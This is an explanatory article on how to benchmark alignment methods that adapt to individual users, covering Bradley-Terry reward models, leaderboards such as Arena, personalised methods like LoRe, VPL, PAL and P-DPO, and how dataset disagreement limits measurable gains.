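# Benchmarking alignment methods that adapt to individual users

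## What a standard benchmark holds fixed

Aligning a language model means getting it to behave as people want. Developers of chat assistants usually align one model to the combined preferences of many people and give everyone that model. An adaptation method instead uses information about one user, such as their ratings, past conversations or stated preferences, to produce a model, a prompt or a scoring rule fitted to that user. The resulting system for one person at one moment is an adapted instance. Two people using the same product may therefore be talking to different systems.

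This makes it hard to tell which adaptation method is best. Researchers usually compare language models with benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with a shared standard of correctness. A benchmark assumes that each system being tested is a single, unchanging model. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) found no generally accepted way to evaluate adaptive methods.

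### Preference data and the reward model

Some qualities of a good answer, such as tone or the right amount of detail, are easy to recognise but hard to define with rules. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known technique for such cases, learns them from people's choices. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the technique into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Second, they train another model, the reward model, to give any response a score that predicts how much people will like it. They typically collect the preference data for this by showing a person two responses to the same prompt and recording which one the person prefers. Third, they adjust the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

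The link between choices and numbers is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two responses to one prompt, then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%. Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, identifies this as logistic regression on reward differences.

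The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change any predicted choice, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself, and rewards fitted separately to two people have no common zero point. The formula also has no term for the person choosing. If half of the annotators pick the shorter of two answers nine times out of ten, and the other half pick the longer one just as often, the pooled votes split evenly and the fitted difference is zero. The reward model then gives each answer a 50% chance for every annotator, even though each annotator is highly predictable.

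### From answers and votes to a score

*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark as a set of test items Q and a scoring function s. Each model f answers every item. The score s(f, Q) is usually an average that weights all items equally, and models are ranked by this score.

HLE-Diamond is a current test of this type. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI made it from Humanity's Last Exam, their earlier collection of very hard academic questions, by correcting the questions and reducing them to 1,000. The testing firm Artificial Analysis describes how it runs the test in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It gives every model the same official instructions, allows no tools and takes one answer per question. A single judging model then checks the answers against the reference answers, and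 the score is the percentage correct. Small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better. On the leaderboard for the original exam, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a model's rank depends on how many others have a confidence interval wholly above its own, and five models with accuracies from 44.3% to 46.5% share second place.

A preference leaderboard ranks models by people's votes instead of an answer key. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the platform now called Arena, where a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes. A Bradley-Terry fit to these votes compares whole models rather than single responses and gives each model one rating. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard listed 427 models, based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of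 Gemini 4 Argon. On the usual chess-style scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, a 7-point lead predicts that Carbon will win about 51% of the decisive votes between the two. Arena also publishes a rank spread for each model, which gives the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow.

Giving each model one rating fixes the odds for every pair, including pairs that nobody has compared directly. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that these odds are inaccurate for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. Adapted instances that share a base model are also closely related, so ratings based on their results against other models might well understate the gap between them, though Bakshi and colleagues tested only ordinary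 models.

### Four assumptions, and where they already bend

The exam score and the Arena rating both rest on four assumptions: the system does not change during the test, all systems face the same items, one standard of correctness holds for everybody, and the order of the items does not matter.

Arena keeps the model fixed by rule. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that gets a score for a model before release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site also draws new models after every vote, and the earlier conversation may not carry over. An adaptation method entered there would therefore have almost no history (the ratings, conversations or profile from which it may learn about one user).

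Model versions do change in practice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, cite earlier work in which the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently in March and June 2023 under the same name. The 12 July 2026 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) restricts Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards.

Every model tested on HLE-Diamond gets the same questions. On Arena, each pair of models gets different prompts, so comparisons rely on random assignment and on reweighting for how often the site draws each model. Even when the questions are the same, the set-up can differ. By default, Artificial Analysis sets the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, to 0 for models that answer at once and to 0.6 for models that reason first. It grades models that cannot read images on all 1,000 questions,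 including 272 whose picture they never receive. The items also change between editions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test, from its index because the test had become so easy that it no longer separated the best models.

The third assumption, that the right answer is the same for everyone, is weakest when a benchmark pools votes. An exam question has the same right answer for every reader, but *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) points out that a leaderboard that averages everyone's votes assumes the voters share their preferences. The Arena data behind *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) do not identify the voters, and one person may have cast many of the votes.

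Users' standards also shift over time. Chen and colleagues studied about 1.26 million votes in which people compared two unnamed models whose versions stayed fixed. The votes date from between May 2023 and August 2024. "Both are bad" verdicts averaged 17.1% of votes, and their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose within individual voters too. Yet the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, so side-by-side choices remained comparable over time even as absolute verdicts grew harsher. An adaptive method may need weeks to gather a user's history, so a user whose rating stays flat from January to March may be receiving better answers and judging them more strictly. If the user also rates one frozen system on both dates, the tester can estimate how far the standard has moved.

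The order of results does not affect a plain average. Nor does the order of votes affect a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all votes at once. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a preference platform for scientific questions, contrasts this with online Elo ratings, which change after every comparison and can depend on the sequence. Testers sometimes take steps to prevent order effects. The tasks in AA-Briefcase, an office-work test by Artificial Analysis, belong to projects that last several weeks, but each model does every task in a separate run without its own earlier work. Later tasks may come with standard files that are the same for all models.

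In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from comparisons that start in the middle of an ordinary chat. Models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier turns, so Arena added a term to its fit to correct for this. The earlier chat is a small history, and Arena has good reason to treat its effect as a bias, since it wants to rate fixed models. But someone testing an adaptation method wants to measure how history affects the user's choice.

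### The score of an adaptive method

For a fixed model, s(f, Q) is enough. An adaptive method needs more arguments. Xie and colleagues take the first step by making the reward depend on the user, so that r(x, y, u) measures how well response y to prompt x suits user u. The same idea extends to the whole test. Let M be an adaptation method and A the instance that it produces for user u from history h within budget b, as it stands at time t. Its score is

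S(M; u, h, b, t, j) = the average of j(x, A(x), u) over the held-out items x of user u.

Held-out items are prompts and judgements from the same user that the tester withholds from the method. The adaptation budget b limits how much history, user effort and computation the method may use for each user. The judge j may be the user, a reward model, or a simulated user, which is a language model instructed or trained to act as a person. If M returns the same model for every user, all users get the same items, and j is an answer key, the formula reduces to s(f, Q).

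Each of the five arguments undoes something that the standard benchmark holds fixed:

- The user u removes the single standard of correctness, because a reply that suits one person can be wrong for another. When the held-out prompts come from the user's own conversations, the items differ from person to person as well.
- The history h extends the problem of unequal items to the period before the test. Two methods may answer the same held-out prompts after learning from different material. Order matters inside h too, since a method that updates after every rating can end up somewhere else if the same ratings arrive in reverse.
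- The budget b means that there is no one system to test. More preference pairs or more computation produce another instance.
- Time t lets the instance change during the test. If it goes on learning from the user's reactions, the system that answers the fiftieth prompt is no longer the one that answered the first, and the order of the prompts begins to affect the score. The user's tastes may move as well.
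- The judge j becomes part of the standard. Scale Labs expects a different judging model to alter results only in edge cases, since a reference answer settles most verdicts. Without a reference answer, replacing the user by a simulated user may change what counts as a good response.

### When the winner depends on where the test stops

This example compares two methods, P and Q, using invented scores out of 100. The users, judge and held-out items stay fixed, and only the number of preference pairs from each user varies.

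| Preference pairs per user | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 68 |
| 100 | 64 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 72 |

Q leads by 8 points in a test that stops at 10 pairs, but P leads by 8 in one that stops at 1,000. If scores change linearly with the logarithm of the number of pairs between 100 and 1,000, the two methods tie at about 270 pairs. Averaging the rows puts Q ahead, 70 to 68, but only because it gives equal weight to three amounts of data that real users will not supply equally often.

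The little evidence here suggests that most users would supply few comparisons, which favours the top of the table. In the public Arena data that Gârbacea and colleagues used, only 115 of 13,383 users had voted at least 25 times. At half a minute per comparison, 1,000 pairs would take a person more than eight hours. A product that learns from years of daily use could still collect that many, and its makers would be right to choose P. A claim that P is better than Q therefore needs to include the budget of comparisons per user.

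### Comparing instances and comparing methods

Suppose P and Q have each produced an instance for one user, Ana, from the same 100 preference pairs. The tester freezes both instances, gives them the same new prompts and lets Ana choose between the responses without knowing which is which. All four assumptions hold again for this one user, so an ordinary benchmark can measure which system suits Ana better.

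It supports much weaker conclusions about P and Q. Ana may be an unusual user, or P may happen to learn little from her particular 100 pairs. Even if Q leads by 6 points on average at this budget, P can still produce the better instance for many people. Comparing the methods requires repeating the whole procedure, including adaptation, for many users at a stated budget and averaging S over the users and their histories.

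Asking Ana more questions can't replace testing more users. If the true gap between P's and Q's instances varies across users with standard deviation τ, and each judgement adds independent noise with standard deviation ν, then the standard error of the average gap over N users with n judgements each is √(τ²/N + ν²/(Nn)). If τ is 10 points and ν is 50, for example, a thousand judgements from Ana alone leave a standard error of about 10 points, more than any gap in the table above. Collecting ten judgements from each of a hundred users instead reduces it to below 2 points, but each method then has to adapt to a hundred users separately.

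## How alignment methods adapt to one user

Alignment methods can adapt to individual users with a separate prompt or a separate model for each one. Xie and colleagues group these methods by when they adapt. Training-time methods change the model, either by giving each user some separate parameters or by training one model to respond to information about the user. Test-time methods steer an unchanged model as it generates text, using the prompt or a reward.

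Most methods that learn from ratings have the same basic structure. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, separate the parameters θ, which all users share, from a user part z, which some procedure g computes from one user's history h:

z = g(h; θ).

The methods differ in what z is, how much work g takes, and what the finished system produces. The system may score an existing response, assign it a probability, or generate a new response.

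Suppose a user called Jonas has compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. He chose the shorter answer in 16 pairs and the longer one in the other four, which were all about cooking.

### Putting the user into the prompt

The prompt is the text a language model receives before it writes. A prompt method adds information about the user to the prompt, so z is ordinary text and the model often needs no further training. This text can be a profile. PRISM, a dataset of conversations between chatbots and about 1,500 people, includes instructions that each participant wrote for the model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) tested those instructions as prompts.

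The text can also be a description that a language model infers from the user's history. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) supplies such descriptions to reward models as prompts, so they can adapt how responses are scored as well as how they are written. In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of more than 1.3 million personalised preference examples and developed two approaches. One conditions the model directly on a description of the user, while the other first models the user's likely preferences.

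Retrieval uses a user's history directly. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests one such method. When a user asks something new, the method finds that user's three past comparisons with the most similar prompts. It measures similarity between embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts. A language model then receives the three comparisons in its prompt and predicts which of two new responses the user will prefer.

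Rezk and colleagues also let the model write with such examples in its prompt. To rank an existing response y to a prompt x, they compute

s(y) = (1/|y|) Σ log π(y_t | examples, x, y_<t).

Here π is the probability that the language model gives to the next token (a word or part of a word), y_<t stands for the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all |y| tokens of the response. Without the division by |y|, long responses would tend to score lower, because every extra token lowers the total.

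Suppose Jonas has compared 20 pairs of answers, four of them about cooking. If he asks for a pancake recipe, a good retrieval system will put three of the cooking comparisons into the prompt, and the model can infer from them that he wants detail. If he asks how to reset a router, the system will retrieve three other comparisons, in which he chose the shorter answer. In both cases, the other 17 comparisons have no influence on the reply. A summary such as "prefers short answers" would draw on all 20 but lose the exception for cooking. Retrieval works even if Jonas is new to the system, because it needs only the text of his comparisons. The drawback that Xie and colleagues stress is that a long history will eventually exceed the fixed length of the prompt.

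### One reward model per user

At the other extreme, Dong and colleagues train a separate reward model on each user's comparisons alone, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry objective. The system then stores a whole trained model for each user. Rezk and colleagues include a lighter version that stores only a trained part of the model per user, in the form of a small network.

Such a model can in theory fit its user perfectly, but according to Shenfeld and colleagues it usually needs thousands of comparisons. Jonas's 20 comparisons are compatible with many explanations. If the longer answers also contained more bullet points, the model may learn that he dislikes bullet points. Other people's ratings could help to separate the effect of length from that of bullet points, but this method doesn't use them. It also requires a separate training run for each user.

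Dong and colleagues describe a simple way to share data across users, which they call conditional reward modelling. They train one reward model for everyone and put the user's ID number before each prompt. The model can then learn the preferences associated with each ID, but it can't infer anything from an ID that wasn't in the training data.

### Shared reward models with a small user part

A more efficient design learns from many users how tastes vary, then estimates where each new user fits within that range. Film recommender systems work similarly.

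**LoRe.** In the method that Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, propose, one shared network gives each response B scores, and each user has B weights for combining them:

r(x, y, u) = w_1 R_1(x, y) + … + w_B R_B(x, y).

A user's weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. Training fits the network and the training users' weights together. For a new user, the method keeps the network fixed and fits only that user's B weights.

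Suppose B is 2 and the two scores happen to track brevity and detail. Suppose also that in each of Jonas's 20 pairs, the shorter answer scores 2 higher on brevity and 2 lower on detail. If w is his weight on brevity and 1 − w is his weight on detail, the shorter answer's reward is higher by 2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2. The best fit makes σ(4w − 2) equal to 16/20, the share of pairs in which he chose the shorter answer. This gives a weight of about 0.85 on brevity and 0.15 on detail.

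In a new pair, a short answer scores 1 on brevity and 0 on detail, and a long answer scores 0 on brevity and 2 on detail. Jonas's rewards for them are 0.85 and 0.30, so the model predicts a 63% chance that he chooses the short one. A user with equal weights would have rewards of 0.5 and 1, and a 62% chance of choosing the long one.

The method stores only these two weights for Jonas, and they don't reflect his exception for cooking. Another score that favours detail only in recipes could capture it, but the network would have to learn that score from other users' data.

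**PReF**, by Shenfeld and colleagues, uses the same product of a user vector and response features, r = w · φ(x, y). Its weights may be negative, so a feature can count against a response. Training is delicate because both factors are unknown. For example, doubling all the features and halving all the weights leaves every prediction unchanged, and the result can depend heavily on the random starting values. PReF therefore starts from a singular value decomposition (SVD), which approximates a large table by a product of smaller ones. The table here records which response each user preferred in each pair, so many users need to have judged the same pairs. A penalty on large user weights then limits the scale. Once the features are fixed, finding a new user's vector is ordinary logistic regression. PReF can also choose which pairs to show that user.

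*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes LoRe and PReF for storing each user's weights as a single point without recording their uncertainty. With 20 ratings, the uncertainty is large. A 95% confidence interval for a share of 16 in 20 is about 58% to 92%, which corresponds to any brevity weight from 0.58 to the maximum of 1 in the LoRe example.

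**Variational preference learning (VPL).** Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, keep a measure of uncertainty and also avoid fitting anything for a new user. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the responses in the user's past comparisons into embeddings.
2. An encoder combines each pair of embeddings into one vector, and then merges the vectors of all the pairs.
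3. The encoder outputs the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution q over possible user vectors z.
4. A reward network takes a vector z from this distribution, together with a new response, and returns r(x, y, z).

Training maximises

E[log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))] − KL(q(z | h) ‖ p(z)),

where y⁺ is the response that the user chose and y⁻ the one that the user rejected. The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's choices. The second is a penalty that grows as q moves away from a common distribution p. It keeps the users' vectors in one region, so that a stranger's vector is likely to resemble some that the reward network has met in training.

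The encoder belongs to the shared part θ, so Jonas's ratings pass through it once, and the resulting vector is his user part. Poddar and colleagues compare their set-up for language models to a survey in which each user answers between 2 and 8 questions from a known list. Twenty ratings of arbitrary answers are a different kind of input, and a tester would have to decide whether to use them all. The version of VPL in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* sets the spread to zero during evaluation, so the same history always gives the same vector. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes further use of the uncertainty by reducing the user vector's effect on the reward when the signal about the user's preferences is weak.

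**PAL.** Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, give each user an ideal point, an imaginary best response in the space of embeddings. The score is the squared distance from it:

d(x, y, u) = ‖f(x, y) − f(a)‖², with a = w_1 p_1 + … + w_K p_K.

All users share the K prototype points p and the learned mapping f, so the system stores only K weights for each user. A lower score is better. With an ideal point, an answer can be too short as well as too long. In LoRe, if the brevity score keeps rising as answers get shorter, Jonas's reward does too. A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, which could accommodate his taste in recipes. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula. For a new user, PAL can start from an average of the known users and then fit the weights as ratings come in.

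**Group preference optimisation (GPO)** (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) adds a separate transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that learns to predict preferences from examples. Each example combines the embedding of a prompt and response with the score that a group or person gave that response. Each training step takes one group's data, splits it at random into examples and targets, and adjusts the transformer to predict the targets. The trained transformer can then use a new user's examples to predict that person's other scores, with no further training. It receives no information about the order of the examples, so Jonas's ratings would give the same result in any order.

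Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on opinion surveys, where it predicted how a group or an individual would distribute preference over the options of a multiple-choice question. Such tests don't require the system to write an answer.

### P-DPO: learned tokens for each user

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on a mathematical relation. If a model π is the best possible compromise between earning a high reward and staying close to its starting version π₀, the reward must equal

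r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x.

The constant β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting version. The last term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, so the model's own probabilities can replace the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, define

Δ = β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)).

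Ordinary DPO minimises −log σ(Δ) over all comparisons, whoever made them.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, turn this into personalised DPO (P-DPO). They put a few learned tokens for each user in front of the prompt. These tokens are not words. They are lists of numbers of the same size as the model's word embeddings, and training adjusts them along with the model. The loss for one comparison has two terms:

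loss = −[α log σ(Δ_user) + (1 − α) log σ(Δ_generic)].

The method computes Δ_user with the user's own tokens and Δ_generic with tokens shared by all users. In the main version, a user's tokens are the shared tokens plus a personal offset. The weight α balances Δ_user and Δ_generic, and Li and colleagues set it to 0.5 in their first two experiments, with ten tokens per user. The language model Llama 3 8B has embeddings with 4,096 entries, so ten tokens require about 41,000 numbers per user. A second version builds each user's tokens from K shared sets of tokens, so it needs only K weights per user.

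If Jonas is one of the training users, each of his 20 comparisons enters the loss twice. The generic term weighs them against everyone else's ratings. If most people prefer longer answers, the generic tokens will lead to longer answers, and Jonas's offset can adjust for how his preference differs. The offset might even learn his exception for cooking, because the tokens interact with the rest of the prompt, but it has only four examples to learn from.

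If Jonas arrives after training, his 20 ratings have no effect and he gets the generic tokens, though he can also give the model a written description of himself. A tester could freeze the language model and fit an offset to his ratings, much as LoRe fits its weights, but this would add to the method that Li and colleagues describe.

P-DPO trains a model that generates text, so its outputs can show behaviour that rankings would not. In one experiment, Li and colleagues relabelled comparisons by ten annotators so that three of them always preferred the shorter summary. For these three, the trained model produced empty summaries, which are optimal if shorter is always better, even though the training data contained none.

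### Reward-guided decoding

A reward model only scores responses, so it needs help to produce one. The developer could train a separate language model on each user's rewards, which is expensive. Another option is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N complete responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Reward-guided decoding applies the reward at every token instead. At each step it takes the language model's most probable next tokens and picks the token v with the highest value of

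log π(v | x, y_<t) + λ r(v | x, y_<t).

The first part favours fluent text, and the second favours text that the reward model predicts this user will like. The number λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a reply to Jonas could begin with "Great", as in "Great question!", or with "Yes". The language model assigns these words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and Jonas's reward model assigns them rewards of 0.2 and 0.9. Each word's total is the natural log of its probability plus λ times its reward. With λ = 0.5, the totals are −0.59 for "Great" and −0.75 for "Yes", so the reply begins with "Great". With λ = 1, they are −0.49 and −0.30, so it begins with "Yes".

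Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ, which is a problem because reward models can differ widely in scale. Rezk and colleagues found such differences even between models trained with the same algorithm, and chose λ separately for each model. Poddar and colleagues had a similar problem with differences in scale between users when they trained simulated robots on VPL's rewards. They replaced each option's raw reward with its average probability of being preferred to other options, which always lies between 0 and 1.

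Guided decoding is also harder for a reward model than ranking is. Reward models are usually trained on complete responses, but guided decoding requires useful scores for responses that have just begun.

### What each family can be tested on

In this table, the "added step" is guided decoding, best-of-N sampling or further training of a language model on the rewards.

| Family | Stored per user | Ranks given responses | Gives text a likelihood | Writes text | New user |
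|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt methods | Text | Yes | Yes, if the tester can see token probabilities | Yes | Works at once |
| One reward model per user | A trained model or part of one | Yes | No | With an added step | Needs a new training run |
| VPL | One vector | Yes | No | With an added step | Works at once |
| GPO | Scored examples | Yes | No | With an added step | Works at once |
| LoRe, PReF | A few weights | Yes | No | With an added step | Works after fitting the weights |
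| PAL | A few weights | Yes | No | With an added step, but no support for guided decoding | Works after fitting the weights |
| P-DPO | Learned tokens, or weights on shared tokens | Yes, by likelihood | Yes | Yes | Gets the generic tokens |

A ranking test can be applied to every family, but the families rank responses by different quantities. Rezk and colleagues report reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the user's choice higher. They leave this entry blank for P-DPO and for prompting, which have no separate reward model. Dong and colleagues included the idea behind P-DPO in a comparison of reward models by applying its two-term loss to a reward model. Their result is evidence about the loss and the user embeddings, but little evidence about the language model that P-DPO would have produced.

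Rezk and colleagues left PAL out of their test based on guided decoding, stating without explanation that PAL does not support it. PAL's formula scores single responses, and reversing the sign of the distance would turn it into a reward, so the obstacle may lie in the implementation. The omission matters because PAL had the highest reward accuracy on one of their three datasets. They could probably have tested PAL with best-of-N sampling, which needs scores only for complete responses, but they consider that technique too slow for practical use.

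Rezk and colleagues rebuilt PReF before including it in the same test. Guided decoding needs a score for a single, unfinished response, and they describe the original model as one that scores pairs. PReF's formula does give each response a reward, but its starting values come from a table of response pairs. The SVD produces one vector v for each pair, which represents the difference φ(y₁) − φ(y₂), so neither φ(y₁) nor φ(y₂) can be recovered from v alone.

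Their solution uses the embeddings e(y₁) and e(y₂) of the two responses. They look for a matrix W such that

W(e(y₁) − e(y₂)) ≈ v

across all training pairs, and then set φ(y) = W e(y) for each response by itself. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training follows. For any given W and user vector, scoring the responses separately and subtracting gives the same prediction as scoring the pair. The starting values are new, though, and so is the data. Shenfeld and colleagues had filled PRISM's table with simulated judgements, 50 for each prompt, because the real participants hardly ever judged the same pair. Rezk and colleagues used the real, sparse ratings, which give the SVD much less to work with. A poor result for PReF in their test may therefore reflect these changes. Shenfeld and colleagues had generated text from PReF by other means, including best-of-N sampling.

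The choice of test users can also exclude methods. P-DPO in its original form gives every new user the generic tokens, so testing it on new users measures a model without personalisation. Rezk and colleagues do report P-DPO results for new users, but their general procedure computes a user part from each new user's history, which suggests that they fitted new tokens. A test restricted to training users avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure how well VPL or GPO handles new users, and handling them is the main reason for using an encoder.

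The size of the language model raises a similar difficulty. In guided decoding, one small reward model can steer several larger language models. Rezk and colleagues used a reward model of 0.5 billion parameters with language models of up to 7 billion. P-DPO's tokens, however, work only in the model they were trained with. Rezk and colleagues report identical P-DPO figures at all four model sizes, which suggests that they trained it once, at the smallest size, and repeated the numbers. If so, the comparison at 7 billion parameters would be between a small P-DPO model and guided models 14 times as large.

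## How the choice of preference data sets the possible gain

Adapting to individual users helps only where users differ from one another and each user chooses consistently. The comparison is with a pooled baseline, a model trained on all users' data without identifying them. If every user prefers the same response in every pair, the pooled baseline can learn all of these preferences, and no adaptation method can beat it. If users choose at random, no method can gain anything because there is nothing to predict. How far a dataset meets these two conditions depends on where its data come from, and this limits the gain that a benchmark can show for any method.

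### Disagreement, consistency and room

Dong and colleagues describe a preference dataset by four properties:

- **Disagreement between users** is the share of contested pairs, in which at least one user's choice differs from the others'. A stricter version counts only pairs in which at least 30% of users depart from the majority.
- **Consistency within a user** is how reliably a person would make the same choice again.
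- **Minority users** are those whose choices match the majority vote in fewer than half of the pairs.
- **Room for personalisation** is the gap between the accuracy of a pooled model and the limit that users' own consistency sets.

The share of contested pairs rises with the number of users. If each user independently departs from the common preference 13% of the time, about 50% of pairs are contested among five users and 67% among eight. Datasets with different numbers of users are therefore hard to compare on this measure.

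Consistency limits accuracy because no method can reliably predict a choice that the user might make differently tomorrow. The rate at which a person's repeated judgements agree is called the self-consistency ceiling, though it is only an approximate limit. Suppose a user picks their usual favourite with probability p for every pair. Two judgements of the same pair then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a method that always predicts the usual favourite is right with probability p. If the judgements agree 90% of the time, p is about 95%. But if the user is certain about 80% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest, agreement and the best possible accuracy are both 90%. So when agreement is 90%, the true limit is between 90% and about 95%.

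Dong and colleagues assume that human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9, because survey researchers consider a reliability coefficient of 0.7 to 0.9 desirable. Such a coefficient is not a rate of agreement, so 90% is a rough estimate until someone asks the same users to judge the same pairs twice.

### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, including two without personalisation, on three datasets. They also tested the methods on new users and for safety, but the results for users in the training data show the effect of the dataset most clearly.

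In P-SOUPS, a language model answered instructions in contrasting ways along three dimensions: expertise, informativeness and style. The simulated users have opposing preferences by design. Reddit TL;DR contains human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts, and Dong and colleagues used those from the five most active annotators. Personal-LLM uses existing reward models as its users, so each "user" is a fixed scoring rule.

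| Dataset | Users | Contested pairs | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | Accuracy of the majority vote, by user | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | Perfect |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | Unknown |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | Perfect |

One user accounts for most of the disagreement in Personal-LLM, where 87% of pairs are contested. This user's choice differs from the majority vote in 67% of pairs, which makes those pairs contested even if all other users agree.

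The next table gives each method's average reward accuracy with the largest training set for each dataset, which ranged from 35,000 to 100,000 samples.

| Method | P-SOUPS | Reddit TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 65% | 62% |
| Pooled baseline | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| User ID before the prompt | 50% | 61% | 72% |
| Retrieved comparisons in the prompt | 48% | 49% | 51% |
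| VPL | 62% | 64% | 74% |
| GPO | 51% | 59% | 81% |
| One reward model per user | 80% | 62% | 86% |
| Reward model with P-DPO's loss | 86% | 68% | 88% |

On P-SOUPS, where users disagree most, a model trained with P-DPO's loss scores 36 percentage points higher than the user-ID method, the gap that Dong and colleagues emphasise as "36%". On TL;DR, the two methods differ by 7 points. Training a separate model for each user gains 31 points over the pooled baseline on P-SOUPS but loses 2 on TL;DR. Retrieval does no better than chance on any dataset, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the 7-billion-parameter language model it uses. A current model might do much better.

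The choice of data also changes which method does better. GPO beats VPL by 7 points on Personal-LLM but loses to it by 11 on P-SOUPS. The amount of data can also change the ranking. With 1,000 training samples on P-SOUPS, separate models score 74% and training with P-DPO's loss scores 55%. With 10,000 samples, separate models score 79% and training with P-DPO's loss scores 83%.

All three datasets have very few users, which weakens any general claim about the methods. Averaged across Personal-LLM users, P-DPO's loss beats individual models by 3 points. The difference among users ranges from a 15-point lead to a 14-point deficit, so the average has a standard error of about 3 points.

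### Working out the room

On TL;DR, the pooled model has an accuracy of 64% and the ceiling is 90%, which leaves 26 points of possible gain. Personal-LLM leaves the same 26 points, with a pooled accuracy of 74% and a ceiling of 100%, because its simulated users never contradict themselves. Yet the best method gains 14 points over the pooled baseline on Personal-LLM and only 4 on TL;DR.

The majority vote helps to explain the difference. It matches the TL;DR annotators' choices 81% to 87% of the time, so a perfect model of their shared taste would leave only 3 to 9 points for personalisation. The true figure may be a point or so higher, since each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. The other 17 to 23 points separate the actual pooled model from that perfect one, and a better shared model could gain them without any information about individual users. A method that gains 10 points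 on TL;DR has therefore probably learned something about summaries in general. For this reason, the possible gain needs two figures, one measured from the pooled model and one from the majority vote.

The average also hides large differences between users. For the Personal-LLM user who agrees most with the majority, the possible gain over the majority vote is 7 points. For the minority user, the pooled model is right 35% of the time, so the possible gain is 65 points. GPO reaches 81% for this user, individual models 71% and P-DPO's loss 57%. Because each pair has only two responses, reversing the pooled model's choices would give 65%, which is better than P-DPO's loss, the method with the best average. Even with a human ceiling of 90%, the possible gain for the minority user would be 55 points, about six times the largest possible gain over the majority vote on TL;DR.

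This example shows why a benchmark should report results for each user, but it is weak evidence about human minorities. The user here is a model that disagrees with seven other reward models, and it may be a poor reward model.

### Data from real people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) contains 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 participants scored 68,371 responses from 21 language models on a slider, or about 5 conversations and 46 scores per person. Each opening prompt received up to four responses, which make up to six pairs, and each later turn received two. This gives at most about 45 comparisons per person. If a tester holds out 20 of them, the accuracy measured for one person has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. PRISM can therefore support claims about the average over many real users, but hardly any about a particular user.

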